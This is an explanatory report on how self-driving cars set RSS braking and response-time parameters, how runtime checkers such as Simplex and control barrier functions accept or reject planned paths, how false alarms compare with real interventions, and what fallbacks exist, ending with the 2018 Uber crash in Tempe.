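Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies the company's software library for RSS, takes the braking values of 4 and 8 m/s² from a German driving-school rule of thumb. Intel, which bought Mobileye in 2017, presents all its values as suggestions open to discussion. It notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s² and doubts that anyone could or should limit them to less. If the van in the example brakes at 12 m/s² and the car has kept only 40.4 metres behind it, the car hits it at about 29 km/h. Using 12 in the formula would prevent this collision, but Intel warns that a large difference between the two braking values makes a car too defensive for dense traffic.

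Intel starts with a response time of 1 second for the automated car and 2 seconds for every other vehicle, because the software can't detect whether a human is driving the other vehicle. Intel also assumes that the automated car may accelerate at 3.5 m/s² while it responds. With these values, the gap behind the van grows to 65.8 metres.

Much of the required gap comes from the assumed acceleration. In Intel's example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a 2-second response time needs a gap of about 40 metres if it holds its speed and about 80 metres if it accelerates at 4 m/s². German drivers customarily leave 25 metres. Intel suggests assuming that no car accelerates past the speed limit. It decided against relying on the planner's intention not to accelerate, partly because a car can speed up on a downhill slope anyway.

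The sideways values are the weakest of the set. Intel begins with a lane 3 metres wide and a car 2 metres wide, which leaves half a metre on each side. If a neighbour with a 2-second response time could use up more than that half metre, cars in adjacent lanes could not safely pass each other. Equal limits for sideways acceleration and braking would have to stay below 0.1 m/s², and a lane change would then take almost 8 seconds. Intel therefore chose 0.2 m/s² for acceleration and 0.8 m/s² for braking, which use up the half metre exactly. Intel chose these limits to let traffic work under the formula, and it acknowledges that much higher sideways accelerations are physically possible. A driver who swerves to avoid a pothole may well exceed 0.2 m/s².

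### Slopes, ice and worn brakes

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how the distance formula works on real roads. Philip Koopman is a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. Intel paid for the research and employed Jack Weast, which makes the problems listed in this friendly review more telling.

A car can brake only as hard as its tyres can grip, and the maximum grip is the friction coefficient multiplied by the force pressing the tyres onto the road. On a flat road with a coefficient of 0.7, the maximum deceleration is about 6.9 m/s². On a 10% downhill slope, the car presses on the road slightly less and gravity pulls it forward, which reduces the maximum to about 5.9 m/s². With a coefficient of 0.1, roughly that of ice, gravity's pull on the same slope equals the maximum grip, so the car cannot slow down.

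Curves also use up grip, because the tyres have to turn the car as well as stop it. Suppose wet tyres can supply 5 m/s² in total, and the car is doing 20 m/s around a curve with a radius of 100 metres. Following the curve takes 4 m/s² of that. The turning and braking forces act at right angles, so only 3 m/s² remains for braking, and the car needs the 58.8-metre gap from the table.

Overheated or wet brakes, cold tyres and worn tread can weaken the car's braking, and the vehicle ahead may have better brakes or tyres than its maker fitted. Grip can also differ between two vehicles on the same stretch of road. In one of the paper's examples, the leading vehicle brakes in a cleared track through snow while the follower's tyres, slightly to one side, are on ice.

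Sensor readings add to the uncertainty. Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance, however small, of a run of badly wrong measurements. The car may not have time to take enough extra readings to make that chance negligible before it must react. Some events break the formulas' assumptions, such as a boulder that falls in front of the leading vehicle and stops it faster than any brakes could.

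They also corrected the original formula for a follower with better brakes than the leader. For that case, let *c* = (*v* − *u*) + (*a* + *B*)ρ, the speed at which the gap is closing at the end of the response time. The gap then has to be at least:

(*v* − *u*)ρ + ½(*a* + *B*)ρ² + *c*² / (2(*b* − *B*))

This formula applies only when *c* is positive and *b* is greater than *B*, and the car must keep the longer of this distance and the original. The formula gives the 26.9 metres that a car at 30 m/s needs behind a slow-braking lorry at 20 m/s.

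Choosing the worst value for everything is safe but impractical, because a car would then keep the gap it needs on ice even on a dry road. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two vehicles travelling at 25 m/s, with a half-second response time. If the leading vehicle brakes at no more than 1 *g* (9.8 m/s²) and the follower at no less than 0.6 *g*, the gap is 40.5 metres. It grows to 100 metres if the follower can manage only 0.3 *g*, and to 695 metres on ice, at 0.05 *g*.

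They also reject putting probabilities into the formula, since that would lose much of the benefit of a proof. Instead, they divide the conditions the car is designed for into many narrow sets, called micro operational design domains. One might cover dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 miles an hour, and another icy hills. Each set has fixed bounds, so engineers can prove that the distance calculated for it is safe, and testers can reproduce its worst case on a track. The software picks the current set using evidence such as temperature, maps and recent events. In near-freezing weather, the car would switch to the values for ice before a bridge. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would switch to very low speeds, because a child often follows.

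This makes the proof usable but moves the uncertainty into the choice of set. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge this, and they left the mathematics of switching between sets to future work. A car that mistakes black ice for dry road keeps 40.5 metres where it needs 695, and the proof for dry road does not apply. Mobileye's 2018 paper on driver assistance proposed a map, built from the data of many cars, that would record road conditions and actual behaviour on every road and help regulators set rules for each one. Such a map can reliably record a steep hill, but it is unlikely to show oil that spilled a minute ago.

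### Fitting the rule to recorded driving

Researchers have also tried to tune RSS with recordings of ordinary drivers. The most detailed results on car-following come from Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*. They extracted 6,146 motorway scenarios, including 223 near-crashes, from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study. They then added RSS to two simulated controllers. One was the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following another car, and the other used model predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead.

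They also tested a modified version of the rule because they considered the original too conservative. It replaced the assumed maximum acceleration with the car's acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and added a fixed gap for stationary cars. The modified rule gave higher average speeds and smaller gaps, but it made the acceleration unstable until they adjusted the controllers.

The team measured safety by time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. For most of the near-crashes, the average minimum rose from 1.65 seconds with the human drivers to 4.08 seconds with model predictive control and the modified rule. With the Intelligent Driver Model, it rose from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds. RSS made at least 80% of the near-crashes less severe. *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (Hassanin, Wang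 and Wu, 2021) had earlier put that figure at 88%. Because the comparison is with human drivers, some of the gain may come from the controllers not getting distracted rather than from the rule.

Intel's objection also applies to the modification. At a steady 20 m/s, the modification would cut the gap behind the van from 40.4 metres to 35, plus the standstill gap. If the car then accelerates during its response time, because the planner commands it or the road slopes down, it may be too close to stop. Software could prevent the first cause by blocking the throttle, but not the second.

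*Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier effort to calibrate RSS for cut-ins on 200 events from the same Shanghai recordings. That effort found that human drivers predicted the danger and acted early. The basic RSS rule, by contrast, lets a car carry on until the sideways distance is also unsafe.

Near-crashes are rare, so they provide little data for choosing the numbers. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) therefore uses an optimisation that also draws on ordinary safe driving, and applies it to recordings from Los Angeles. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts the motion of other vehicles, estimates RSS values from data for each type of road. On motorways, it uses a response time of 0.8 seconds and a sideways margin of 1 metre, ten times Intel's margin.

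Recordings of ordinary driving can show which values would let a car blend into traffic, but they are poor evidence of whether those values are safe. Many drivers follow too closely without crashing, so values fitted to their behaviour may allow tailgating. The recordings also don't show how hard a particular car can brake on a wet road, since drivers rarely brake as hard as the car can.

Mobileye's own evidence, the white paper on US crash types, doesn't help with choosing the numbers, because Mobileye reasoned through the crashes between road users without putting numbers into the formulas. The paper treats four types of collision with a leading vehicle as one and blames the follower in all of them, whatever the parameters. Other verdicts do depend on the parameters. If a driver cuts in 30 metres ahead at 20 m/s, the cut-in is legitimate when the car behind is expected to brake at 6 m/s²,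 because the minimum gap is 22 metres. At 4 m/s², the minimum is 40.4 metres, and the same cut-in is a violation. Mobileye leaves the values to discussion among companies and standards bodies, probably with regulators' help.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

Regulators have already chosen numbers for one kind of automated driving. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers the approval of Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h.

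Mattas and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre describe several ways to write such a regulation. An authority could set an overall target for crashes and leave the developer to prove that its car meets it. Policymakers want this, but the proof is very hard to produce. The authority could instead set a target over a fixed set of test scenarios, define the situations in which a car must not crash, or prescribe how the car should drive. The researchers see the greatest danger in prescribing driving, because arbitrary limits can force designers into worse solutions. Requiring every car to keep an RSS distance would be an example. Regulation 157 mainly defines situations in which a car must not crash.

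The regulation uses a formula for a slower vehicle cutting in. If the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is more than *w*/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where *w* is the difference in speed. The formula assumes braking at 6 m/s² and allows 0.35 seconds to perceive the vehicle and build up the braking. For a car at 20 m/s and a vehicle that cuts in at 10 m/s, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. RSS would require 59.1 metres with the values used for the braking van. The regulation's formula assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed, whereas RSS assumes that it may brake at 8 m/s² straight away.

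The regulation also defines a simulated "competent and careful" human driver. This driver takes 0.75 seconds to react, then another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 7.6 m/s². It does not brake hard for a cut-in while the time to collision is above 2 seconds. An automated car has to avoid any crash that this driver would avoid.

Mattas and colleagues compared these two models with a simulated driver that obeys RSS and with their own Fuzzy Safety Model. Fuzzy logic grades danger on a scale instead of classing a situation as safe or unsafe, so the model can brake gently at first and harder as the threat grows. They ran the four models through simulated traffic scenarios to see which collisions each could prevent, and checked the results against highD, an open dataset of human motorway driving. They found that anticipation made a large difference to how many collisions were preventable, and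 that the fuzzy model matched the human data best. The proposal to amend Regulation 157 included the fuzzy model.

The researchers compared their own model with its rivals, so the result needs outside confirmation. The result also concerns benchmarks for approving cars, which have to identify the crashes a careful driver would prevent. A model that does this better may not be better as a safety envelope, which has to keep a learned planner out of dangerous situations.

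In *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) compared the regulation's two driver models, the careful driver and the fuzzy one, with real drivers in safety-critical situations. Neither model behaved like the competent, careful driver it was supposed to represent. For example, both can respond only by braking, while a human can also steer.

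### Who decides

Engineers, standards bodies and governments all have a claim to set these values, but so far engineers have set most of them. IEEE 2846, a standard issued in 2022 by the professional association IEEE, lists assumptions that a safety model should make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead may brake and how quickly a driver will respond. It does not set the values, so two companies could both follow it and keep very different gaps behind the same van.

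The Institute of Automated Mobility, an Arizona partnership that includes Mobileye, is trying to determine some of these numbers. Its *Naturalistic Driving Behavior* describes a project to find representative values in existing recordings of US driving, which again raises the problem of fitting a safety rule to drivers' habits.

The newest UN rules apply to automated driving in general. The UN forum for vehicle regulations in Geneva adopted them on 24 June 2026 in two identical versions. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that one version falls under a 1958 agreement, which lets a vehicle approved in one member country be sold in the others without further checks. The other falls under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals.

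The forum's secretary for automated vehicles expects the rules to take effect in January 2027. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) instead gave a date roughly one month after adoption. The January date comes from a named official, and if it holds, the rules are adopted but not yet in force in October 2026.

According to WAM, the regulation requires an automated car to drive at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers must also have their safety management audited, show that their test methods are credible, and monitor their cars after sale. The regulation is closer to an overall safety target than Regulation 157 is, and the announced requirements include no values for braking or response time. A company that uses RSS would still choose its own numbers and have to defend them as part of its evidence that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

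National rules may be more specific. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that China's mandatory standards for Level 3 and Level 4 cars would build on the UN text with more detailed technical requirements.

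## How a separate checker accepts or rejects a planned path

After a company chooses its numbers, a program in the car has to apply them to every plan the learned planner proposes. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which comes from industrial control.

### From factory upgrades to driving

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented Simplex as a way to change control software without shutting down a plant. It describes a research department that found a better way to run a production process. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The standard protection against faults was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, but this made upgrades no easier. If engineers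 upgraded a minority of the computers, the others outvoted the new program, and if they upgraded the majority and the new program had a bug, the plant failed.

Simplex keeps a trusted controller alongside the new one and does not require them to agree. The new controller runs the plant as long as the plant stays within set limits, and otherwise the trusted one takes over. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a computer balancing an upright pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control program while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. According to the report, these changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

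In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha later explained the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but cannot prove the same for a fast one. They can still use the fast program if a checker confirms that its output is in order. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.

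No quick test, like reading through the list, can show that a driving plan is the right one. For physical systems, Sha therefore checks the state that a command would lead to, which is easier. The monitor rejects a command if it might take the system outside the region where the simple controller can keep it stable. It accepts any other command, even a bad one. The Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler second one based on control laws developed for the 747. Sha writes that the main controller should keep the aircraft within the stability envelope of the second.

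In a car, the learned planner plays the role of the complex controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* compares the arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "safety envelope" to mean the simple controller together with the module that decides when to switch. It also describes a layered version, in which the fallback has its own envelope with an even simpler fallback inside it.

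### One cycle, and the condition that makes it sound

Suppose the car repeats this cycle ten times a second. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds. The checker predicts where other road users could be during that time and tests the trajectory against the checker's limits. If the checker accepts the trajectory, the car follows the first tenth of a second of it, and then the next plan replaces it. If the checker rejects it, the fallback takes over.

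This arrangement is sound only if the car switches to the fallback while the fallback can still succeed. The checker therefore has to verify both that the plan itself is free of collisions and that braking would still work from every state in which the car might need it. The plan to hold 20 m/s for two seconds behind the slowing van never brings the gap below 39 metres, so a checker that looked only for collisions would accept it. But if the van then braked as hard as the distance rule assumes, the car would hit it at about 30 km/h.

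How far ahead a checker must test a plan depends on how soon it can revise its decision. A checker that tests the whole two-second plan rejects it at once, because the gap to the car ahead becomes too short after about 0.6 seconds. But the car commits to only a tenth of a second at a time, so a checker that tests only that tenth can accept the plan for the first five cycles and reject it at 0.5 seconds. By then the planner may have reacted to the brake lights, making the intervention unnecessary. If it hasn't, the fallback starts with almost no room to spare.

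Checking also takes time. The distance rule allows half a second for the response, and up to 0.1 seconds of that can pass before the next check begins. Sensing, computing and building up brake pressure have to fit into the remaining 0.4 seconds. Sha requires that the simple controller always run on time and that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt it. A neural network that shares a computer with the checker must not be able to take the checker's processing time, and a plan that arrives late should count as rejected.

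The original Simplex design also requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes this requirement by checking the fallback while the system runs. In each cycle, the checker tests the planner's next command followed by a complete fallback plan. If this sequence passes, the system carries out the command and stores the fallback plan. If it fails, the system carries out the fallback plan it stored earlier. Errors in the fallback program therefore don't make the system unsafe, because it uses only plans that have passed. The paper proves that this design is always safe, and that it leaves the planner in full control when both the planner and the fallback program perform well. As with RSS, the proof depends on the accuracy of the checker's model of the world.

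### Four ways to compute the limit

**RSS distances.** A checker can apply the RSS distance rules and the proper response directly. Intel's open-source C++ library for RSS takes a list of nearby objects, with their speeds and lane positions, and returns limits on the car's lengthwise and sideways acceleration. The library does not detect the objects or operate the brakes, so the developer has to connect it to software that does.

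**Safety Force Field.** *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the chipmaker Nvidia's alternative. Every road user has a safety procedure, which for a car usually means braking firmly to a stop while keeping to its path. A car's claimed set contains every place and time it could occupy while braking at least as hard as that procedure requires, up to the hardest braking possible. The central rule is that road users must start their safety procedures, or do something at least as good, before their claimed sets overlap.

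The proof relies on a claimed set not growing while its owner carries out the procedure. Both road users begin to brake before their sets overlap, so the sets cannot grow into each other. This works only if everyone complies. A car being followed does not have to act, because braking would not help, so the car behind has to keep the two sets apart.

With the braking values used for the van, the car would have to start its safety procedure at a gap of 25 metres, compared with 40.4 metres under RSS. The 15.4-metre difference comes entirely from RSS's allowance for response time and for acceleration during that time. Nistér and colleagues prefer to let each road user account for their own delay, so a car that used the 25-metre figure without adding its own margin would hit the van.

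Nistér and colleagues also handle lengthwise and sideways movement together, which they see as an advantage in slow traffic. A car that edges diagonally into a packed lane is too close to the vehicle behind in both directions, which RSS classes as dangerous. Even at 2 m/s, the RSS minimum gap is 2.1 metres.

**Reachable sets.** Matthias Althoff, Christian Pek and their co-authors compute every position that other road users could lawfully reach. The reachable set must include all of these positions, so it grows quickly. Suppose the van, starting at 20 m/s, may brake at up to 8 m/s² or accelerate at up to 2 m/s². After one second it could be between 16 and 21 metres farther on. After two seconds the range is 24 to 44 metres, and after four it is 25 to 96. The sets stay manageable because the calculation assumes that drivers obey traffic law. If it allowed every oncoming driver to cross the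 centre line, the sets would soon cover the whole road.

A plan passes if the car never enters a place that someone else could occupy at the same moment. The plan to hold 20 m/s behind the van passes for its two seconds, even if the van brakes as hard as it can. The car would travel 40 metres, and the van's rear bumper would still be at least 69 metres from where the car started. But if the car then took half a second to respond and braked at 4 m/s², it would need 100 metres to stop, while the van would stop at 70, so it would hit the van. The Munich group therefore also requires a verified manoeuvre that brings the car from the end of the accepted stretch to a safe state. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, the system switches to the safety controller when the car's own reachable set overlaps an obstacle or another vehicle's set.

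**Control barrier functions.** A control barrier function is a formula for the safety margin that the car has left, called *h*. The car is safe as long as *h* is not negative. The checker limits how fast the margin may shrink:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

The constant γ sets how quickly the car may approach the limit. Since the permitted rate falls as the margin *h* shrinks, *h* cannot drop below zero. In each cycle, the software finds the command closest to the planner's that stays within the permitted rate.

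Suppose the margin *h* is the actual gap to the van minus the 25-metre braking distance, with no allowance for delay, and γ is 0.5 per second. At the start of the plan, the margin is 20 metres. It is shrinking at 7.5 m/s, below the limit of 10 m/s, so the command goes through unchanged. One second later, the margin is 11.6 metres and the limit is 5.8 m/s, but holding the speed would make the margin shrink at 9.4 m/s. Each 1 m/s² of braking reduces that rate by 5 m/s. The software therefore changes the planner's command from holding speed to braking at about 0.7 m/s², far less than the 4 m/s² of the fallback.

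This calculation assumes that the software has the van's current braking rate and that the car's brakes act instantly. Engineers also have to show that the car can always carry out the corrected command. Guan and colleagues consider barrier functions and reachability analysis hard to scale to end-to-end systems that must handle many road users with imperfect perception.

| Method | Inputs | Assumption about others | Guarantee if the assumptions hold |
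|---|---|---|---|
| RSS distances | Positions, speeds, lanes, braking limits, response time | They stay within fixed limits on braking and sideways movement | No collision with a vehicle ahead, and none at all if everyone responds properly |
| Safety Force Field | Obstacles, the car's own motion, optional road structure, a safety procedure for each road user | They start their safety procedures in time | No collision between road users who comply |
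| Reachable sets | Positions, speeds, a road map, limits on motion, traffic rules | They do anything that the limits and rules allow | No contact during the checked period, or afterwards if a verified stop follows |
| Control barrier functions | The state of the car and its surroundings, a model of their motion, a margin formula | They move as the model allows | The margin never becomes negative |

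*Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) describes RSS, the Safety Force Field and reachable sets as versions of one mathematical game between two road users. They differ in how much freedom they give the other player. Reachable sets allow any permitted move, the Safety Force Field allows only safety procedures, and RSS assumes a fixed braking rate. Allowing more freedom protects the car against more kinds of behaviour, but it also makes the checker reject more plans that would have ended safely.

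Some monitors do not compute a physical limit. *Drive the Thoughts* checks whether a trajectory matches the manoeuvre that the driving model described in its written reasoning. This can expose a trajectory that accelerates when the reasoning called for yielding, but a trajectory can match the description and still be dangerous.

### Rejecting, choosing and correcting

A checker can use its limit to reject a plan, choose among several plans or correct a command. If it rejects the plan behind the braking van, the fallback brakes at 4 m/s². If the planner supplies several candidates, the checker could instead choose one that slows down with the van. A checker that can correct commands could add the 0.7 m/s² of braking to the existing plan.

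Rejection needs the least trust, because engineers only have to verify the test and the fallback. It is also the least flexible response. In simulated tests reported in *The Safety Shell* (2023), one perception channel falsely detected an object, and two designs that always made the same intervention braked severely and lost driving time. The paper attributes the loss in one of them, an RSS design, to a lack of alternative plans.

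Choosing among several plans avoids some of this. The planner can rank the candidates by any unverified method, as long as each must pass the same test. *AutoAgent0* takes the highest-ranked proposal that passes. If none does, a language model picks a manoeuvre such as creeping, reversing or steering around an obstacle, and the checker's list of violated rules guides the next attempt. With rejection alone, the system had far fewer collisions but completed slightly fewer routes. The test in *AutoAgent0* also gives credit for progress, so a plan's score does not measure safety alone.

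Correction gives the checker the most power. Nvidia's *Safety Force Field*, the reference page for the company's software module, states that a command that violates a constraint "is corrected to a safe control". The checker then issues the command that reaches the brakes and steering, so engineers have to verify the checker as they would any other controller. A careless correction can make a plan worse. Suppose the planner steers left around a stopped lorry, and the checker removes the steering because another car is alongside. If the checker doesn't also change the speed, the vehicle will hit the lorry.

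### Why rare false alarms still outnumber real ones

A checker that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the car intervenes needlessly about every 28 hours of driving. Now suppose the planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the checker catches every one. There would be 360 needless interventions for each necessary one. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would have four necessary interventions a day and 1,440 needless ones. For the two to be equally common, the checker could raise only one false alarm in 360 million checks.

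The ratio of false alarms to real ones rises as the planner gets better. If the planner improves tenfold and the checker stays the same, there are 3,600 false alarms for every real one. An envelope that was clearly worthwhile around a mediocre planner can therefore become a burden once the planner is good.

*Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) notes that needless braking can injure passengers or cause a collision with the vehicle behind. If more than one in 360 needless interventions led to a crash, the checker would cause more crashes than it prevented, even if every planner error would otherwise have caused a crash. The comparison also depends on severity, since a low-speed bump from behind is worth accepting to prevent a fatal crash.

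The calculation counts an alarm that lasts for several checks as one intervention. It also leaves out rejections that are correct under the rule but unnecessary in hindsight, such as the one behind the van. The safety formula causes these rejections, so they would occur even with perfect sensors.

Engineers can filter out brief errors by requiring several alarms in a row. Requiring three adds two cycles, or 0.2 seconds, to the response time, which raises the minimum gap behind the van from 40.4 to 46.7 metres. This filter does little against an error that persists, such as a shadow that the software wrongly detects as an obstacle in every frame.

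*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) illustrates the other drawback of filtering. It simulates a last-resort emergency brake that waits for consecutive urgent readings. With vehicles crossing the car's path, the system braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.1%. It commanded braking in 26,276 of the 34,663 cases where braking could have prevented a collision, missing about 24%. The design accepts these misses because the main driving system should handle any crossing vehicle that stays visible for longer. These rates are per trial, so a car that met ten comparable harmless crossings an hour would brake needlessly about once every nine hours.

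Developers therefore need to measure both kinds of error. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) argues that a good monitor should increase safety without reducing availability, the share of time the system can do its job. Guan and colleagues warn that an overly strict monitor can leave the car frozen, while a lenient one adds little protection. They want researchers to report what triggers their safety layer, how often it intervenes and how it affects progress. Without the intervention rate, readers may not be able to tell whether a car has few collisions only because it hardly moves.

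### Plans that are safe but ruin the trip

A plan can pass every distance check and still be a bad one. Suppose a car in the left lane needs to take an exit 800 metres ahead. If the planner keeps proposing to stay in that lane at a safe distance from other road users, the checker accepts each plan and the car misses the exit.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built a monitor that checks high-level commands before the car carries them out. The monitor represents a trip by the checkpoints the car must visit, its goal, the areas it must avoid and the fuel it has left. It predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if the car would come too close to a collision or the road's edge, or could no longer complete the trip.

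The new monitor was tested in a simple motorway simulator, using inserted faulty commands that skipped checkpoints, entered forbidden areas or wasted fuel. Each method was tested on 108 simulated trips. Without any monitor, 44% of the trips succeeded, compared with 73% with the new monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the trip errors, and its success rate was also 44%. A simpler monitor, which checked the trip's rules only against the current state, detected errors in 41% of trips but usually stepped in too late, so its success rate was still 44%. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, the new monitor raised success from 28% to 75% over 36 trips.

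The zero for Simplex was bound to happen because Tsai and Hariri inserted faults that a collision check has no information about. The experiment shows that this gap exists, but not how often real planners have such faults. The false-rejection figures are also rough. On trips without inserted faults, the monitor rejected 8% of feasible commands when it looked four steps ahead, 11% at six steps and 2% at eight. The success rates in that test are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests each setting had only a handful of trips.

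The success rate rose from 52% with one step of lookahead to 72% with four, but only to 73% with eight. Tsai and Hariri examined the 30 failed trips and found that the fallback had taken over in all of them. The fallback could only follow the lane and slow down, which does not help a car that needs to change lanes before its exit.

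## What the car does after a plan is rejected

Developers can give a car several fallbacks for a rejected plan. From least to most disruptive, they are a corrected command, a path from a second planner, braking in the lane, pulling over, and waiting for advice from a remote human.

### Five responses

A corrected command barely disturbs the trip. Passengers would hardly notice the 0.7 m/s² of braking that the control barrier function added one second into the plan behind the van. The correction grows quickly with delay, and if the software began correcting only after two seconds, it would have to brake at 2.1 m/s². Correction suits plans that are nearly right, but slightly firmer braking doesn't fix a plan that heads into a closed lane.

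A second planner replaces the whole path, for example by moving the car into an empty lane beside the van. The checker has to test this path like any other, and the second planner must differ enough from the first to avoid making the same mistake. Engineers also need a rule for when to hand control back. Suppose the learned planner regains control as soon as the gap reaches the 40.4-metre minimum, and again proposes to hold the car's speed while the van slows. The checker rejects that plan too, and the car keeps switching between cruising and braking. Returning control only once the gap exceeds the minimum by, say, 10 metres would reduce the switching.

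A car can brake in its lane without a free lane beside it or an alternative path, and the single-lane RSS proof covers this response. Braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s, the car stops five seconds and 50 metres after the brakes engage, and is then stationary in live traffic.

Pulling over gets the car out of the way of traffic, but it takes longer than stopping in its lane and brings the car close to more road users. At 20 m/s, a three-second lane change uses 60 metres, and the car then needs another 50 metres to stop. It relies on its sensors and computers throughout, and a fault in one of them may be why it is stopping.

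A remote human can answer questions that the software can't, such as whether it is safe to proceed. If the person needs ten seconds to look and reply, a car at 20 m/s covers 200 metres before the answer arrives. Remote advice therefore helps a car that is already stationary or moving slowly, but it cannot replace braking.

### When stopping is the wrong place to end

SAE International defines the minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition does not specify where the car must stop, so a car on the hard shoulder can meet it, as can a car stopped in its lane if it cannot reach a safer place.

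A car that stops in its lane can be a serious hazard. A driver who comes up behind at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 158 metres to stop. If the car has stopped just past a bend or the brow of a hill, the driver may not be able to see it from that far away. Under RSS, the driver behind would usually be at fault for the collision, so a car designed only to avoid fault could stop in the fast lane. A car stopped inside a junction can also block traffic in every direction, including ambulances.

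### Proving that the car can reach the shoulder

The original RSS proof guarantees that a car has enough road to brake behind another vehicle, but not that it can reach a safer stopping place. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) considers a car that must stop at a chosen point on the shoulder, and notes that the collision rules are necessary for this but not sufficient. The car could keep a safe distance from everyone and still drive past that point.

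An extension called goal-aware RSS puts the destination into the proof. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* writes each rule as a statement with four parts:

[*P*] α [*Q*] : *S*

Here *P* is a condition on the present situation, α is a manoeuvre, *Q* is the goal and *S* is the safety requirement. The statement means that if *P* is true at the start, the manoeuvre finishes with *Q* true, and *S* remains true throughout. For a pull-over, *Q* is that the car has stopped at the chosen point on the shoulder, and *S* includes keeping the RSS distances on the way.

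In the worked example, the car starts two lanes from the shoulder lane, behind another vehicle, with two more vehicles in the lane between. The researchers divide the pull-over into four steps: line up with a gap, move into the middle lane, move onto the shoulder, and stop at the point. They then work backwards from the last step, which succeeds only if the remaining road is at least the braking distance, *v*²/(2*b*). The move onto the shoulder must therefore end with at least that much road left, which in turn limits the step before it, and so on back to the start. This gives a single condition that a checker can test on the current positions and speeds.

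The first step is difficult because the remaining distance limits which gaps the car can use. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 50 metres for the final stop and 120 metres for two lane changes of three seconds each, the longest time the researchers allow. If a suitable gap is already beside it and it holds its speed until the final stop, it must therefore begin at least 170 metres before the stopping place. If it first has to accelerate at 2 m/s² to 24 m/s to fit between the two vehicles, it needs 260 metres, so it can't do this with only 200 metres left. It could instead slow to 16 m/s and merge behind both vehicles, which takes 146 metres plus whatever distance it covers while waiting for them to get far enough ahead.

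A checker that tests for this condition can start the pull-over while at least one option remains. In the developers' simulations, the goal-aware rule got the car safely to the shoulder, while a version that checked only for collisions failed to reach the goal.

The guarantee is limited because the proof assumes that the other three vehicles stay in their lanes, and the example has no obstacle on the shoulder. People worked through the logical steps by hand, using a program to help with the algebra. Engineers also have to derive a new rule for each kind of scenario. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) extends the method to junctions, but cities contain many more situations than anyone has worked through.

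### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from the car's data.

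Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement and treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

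The car still did not brake hard. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking above 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second so that it could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber added this delay because it was worried about false alarms, and the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software would brake up to its limits only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was traveling at 63 km/h just before it hit her.

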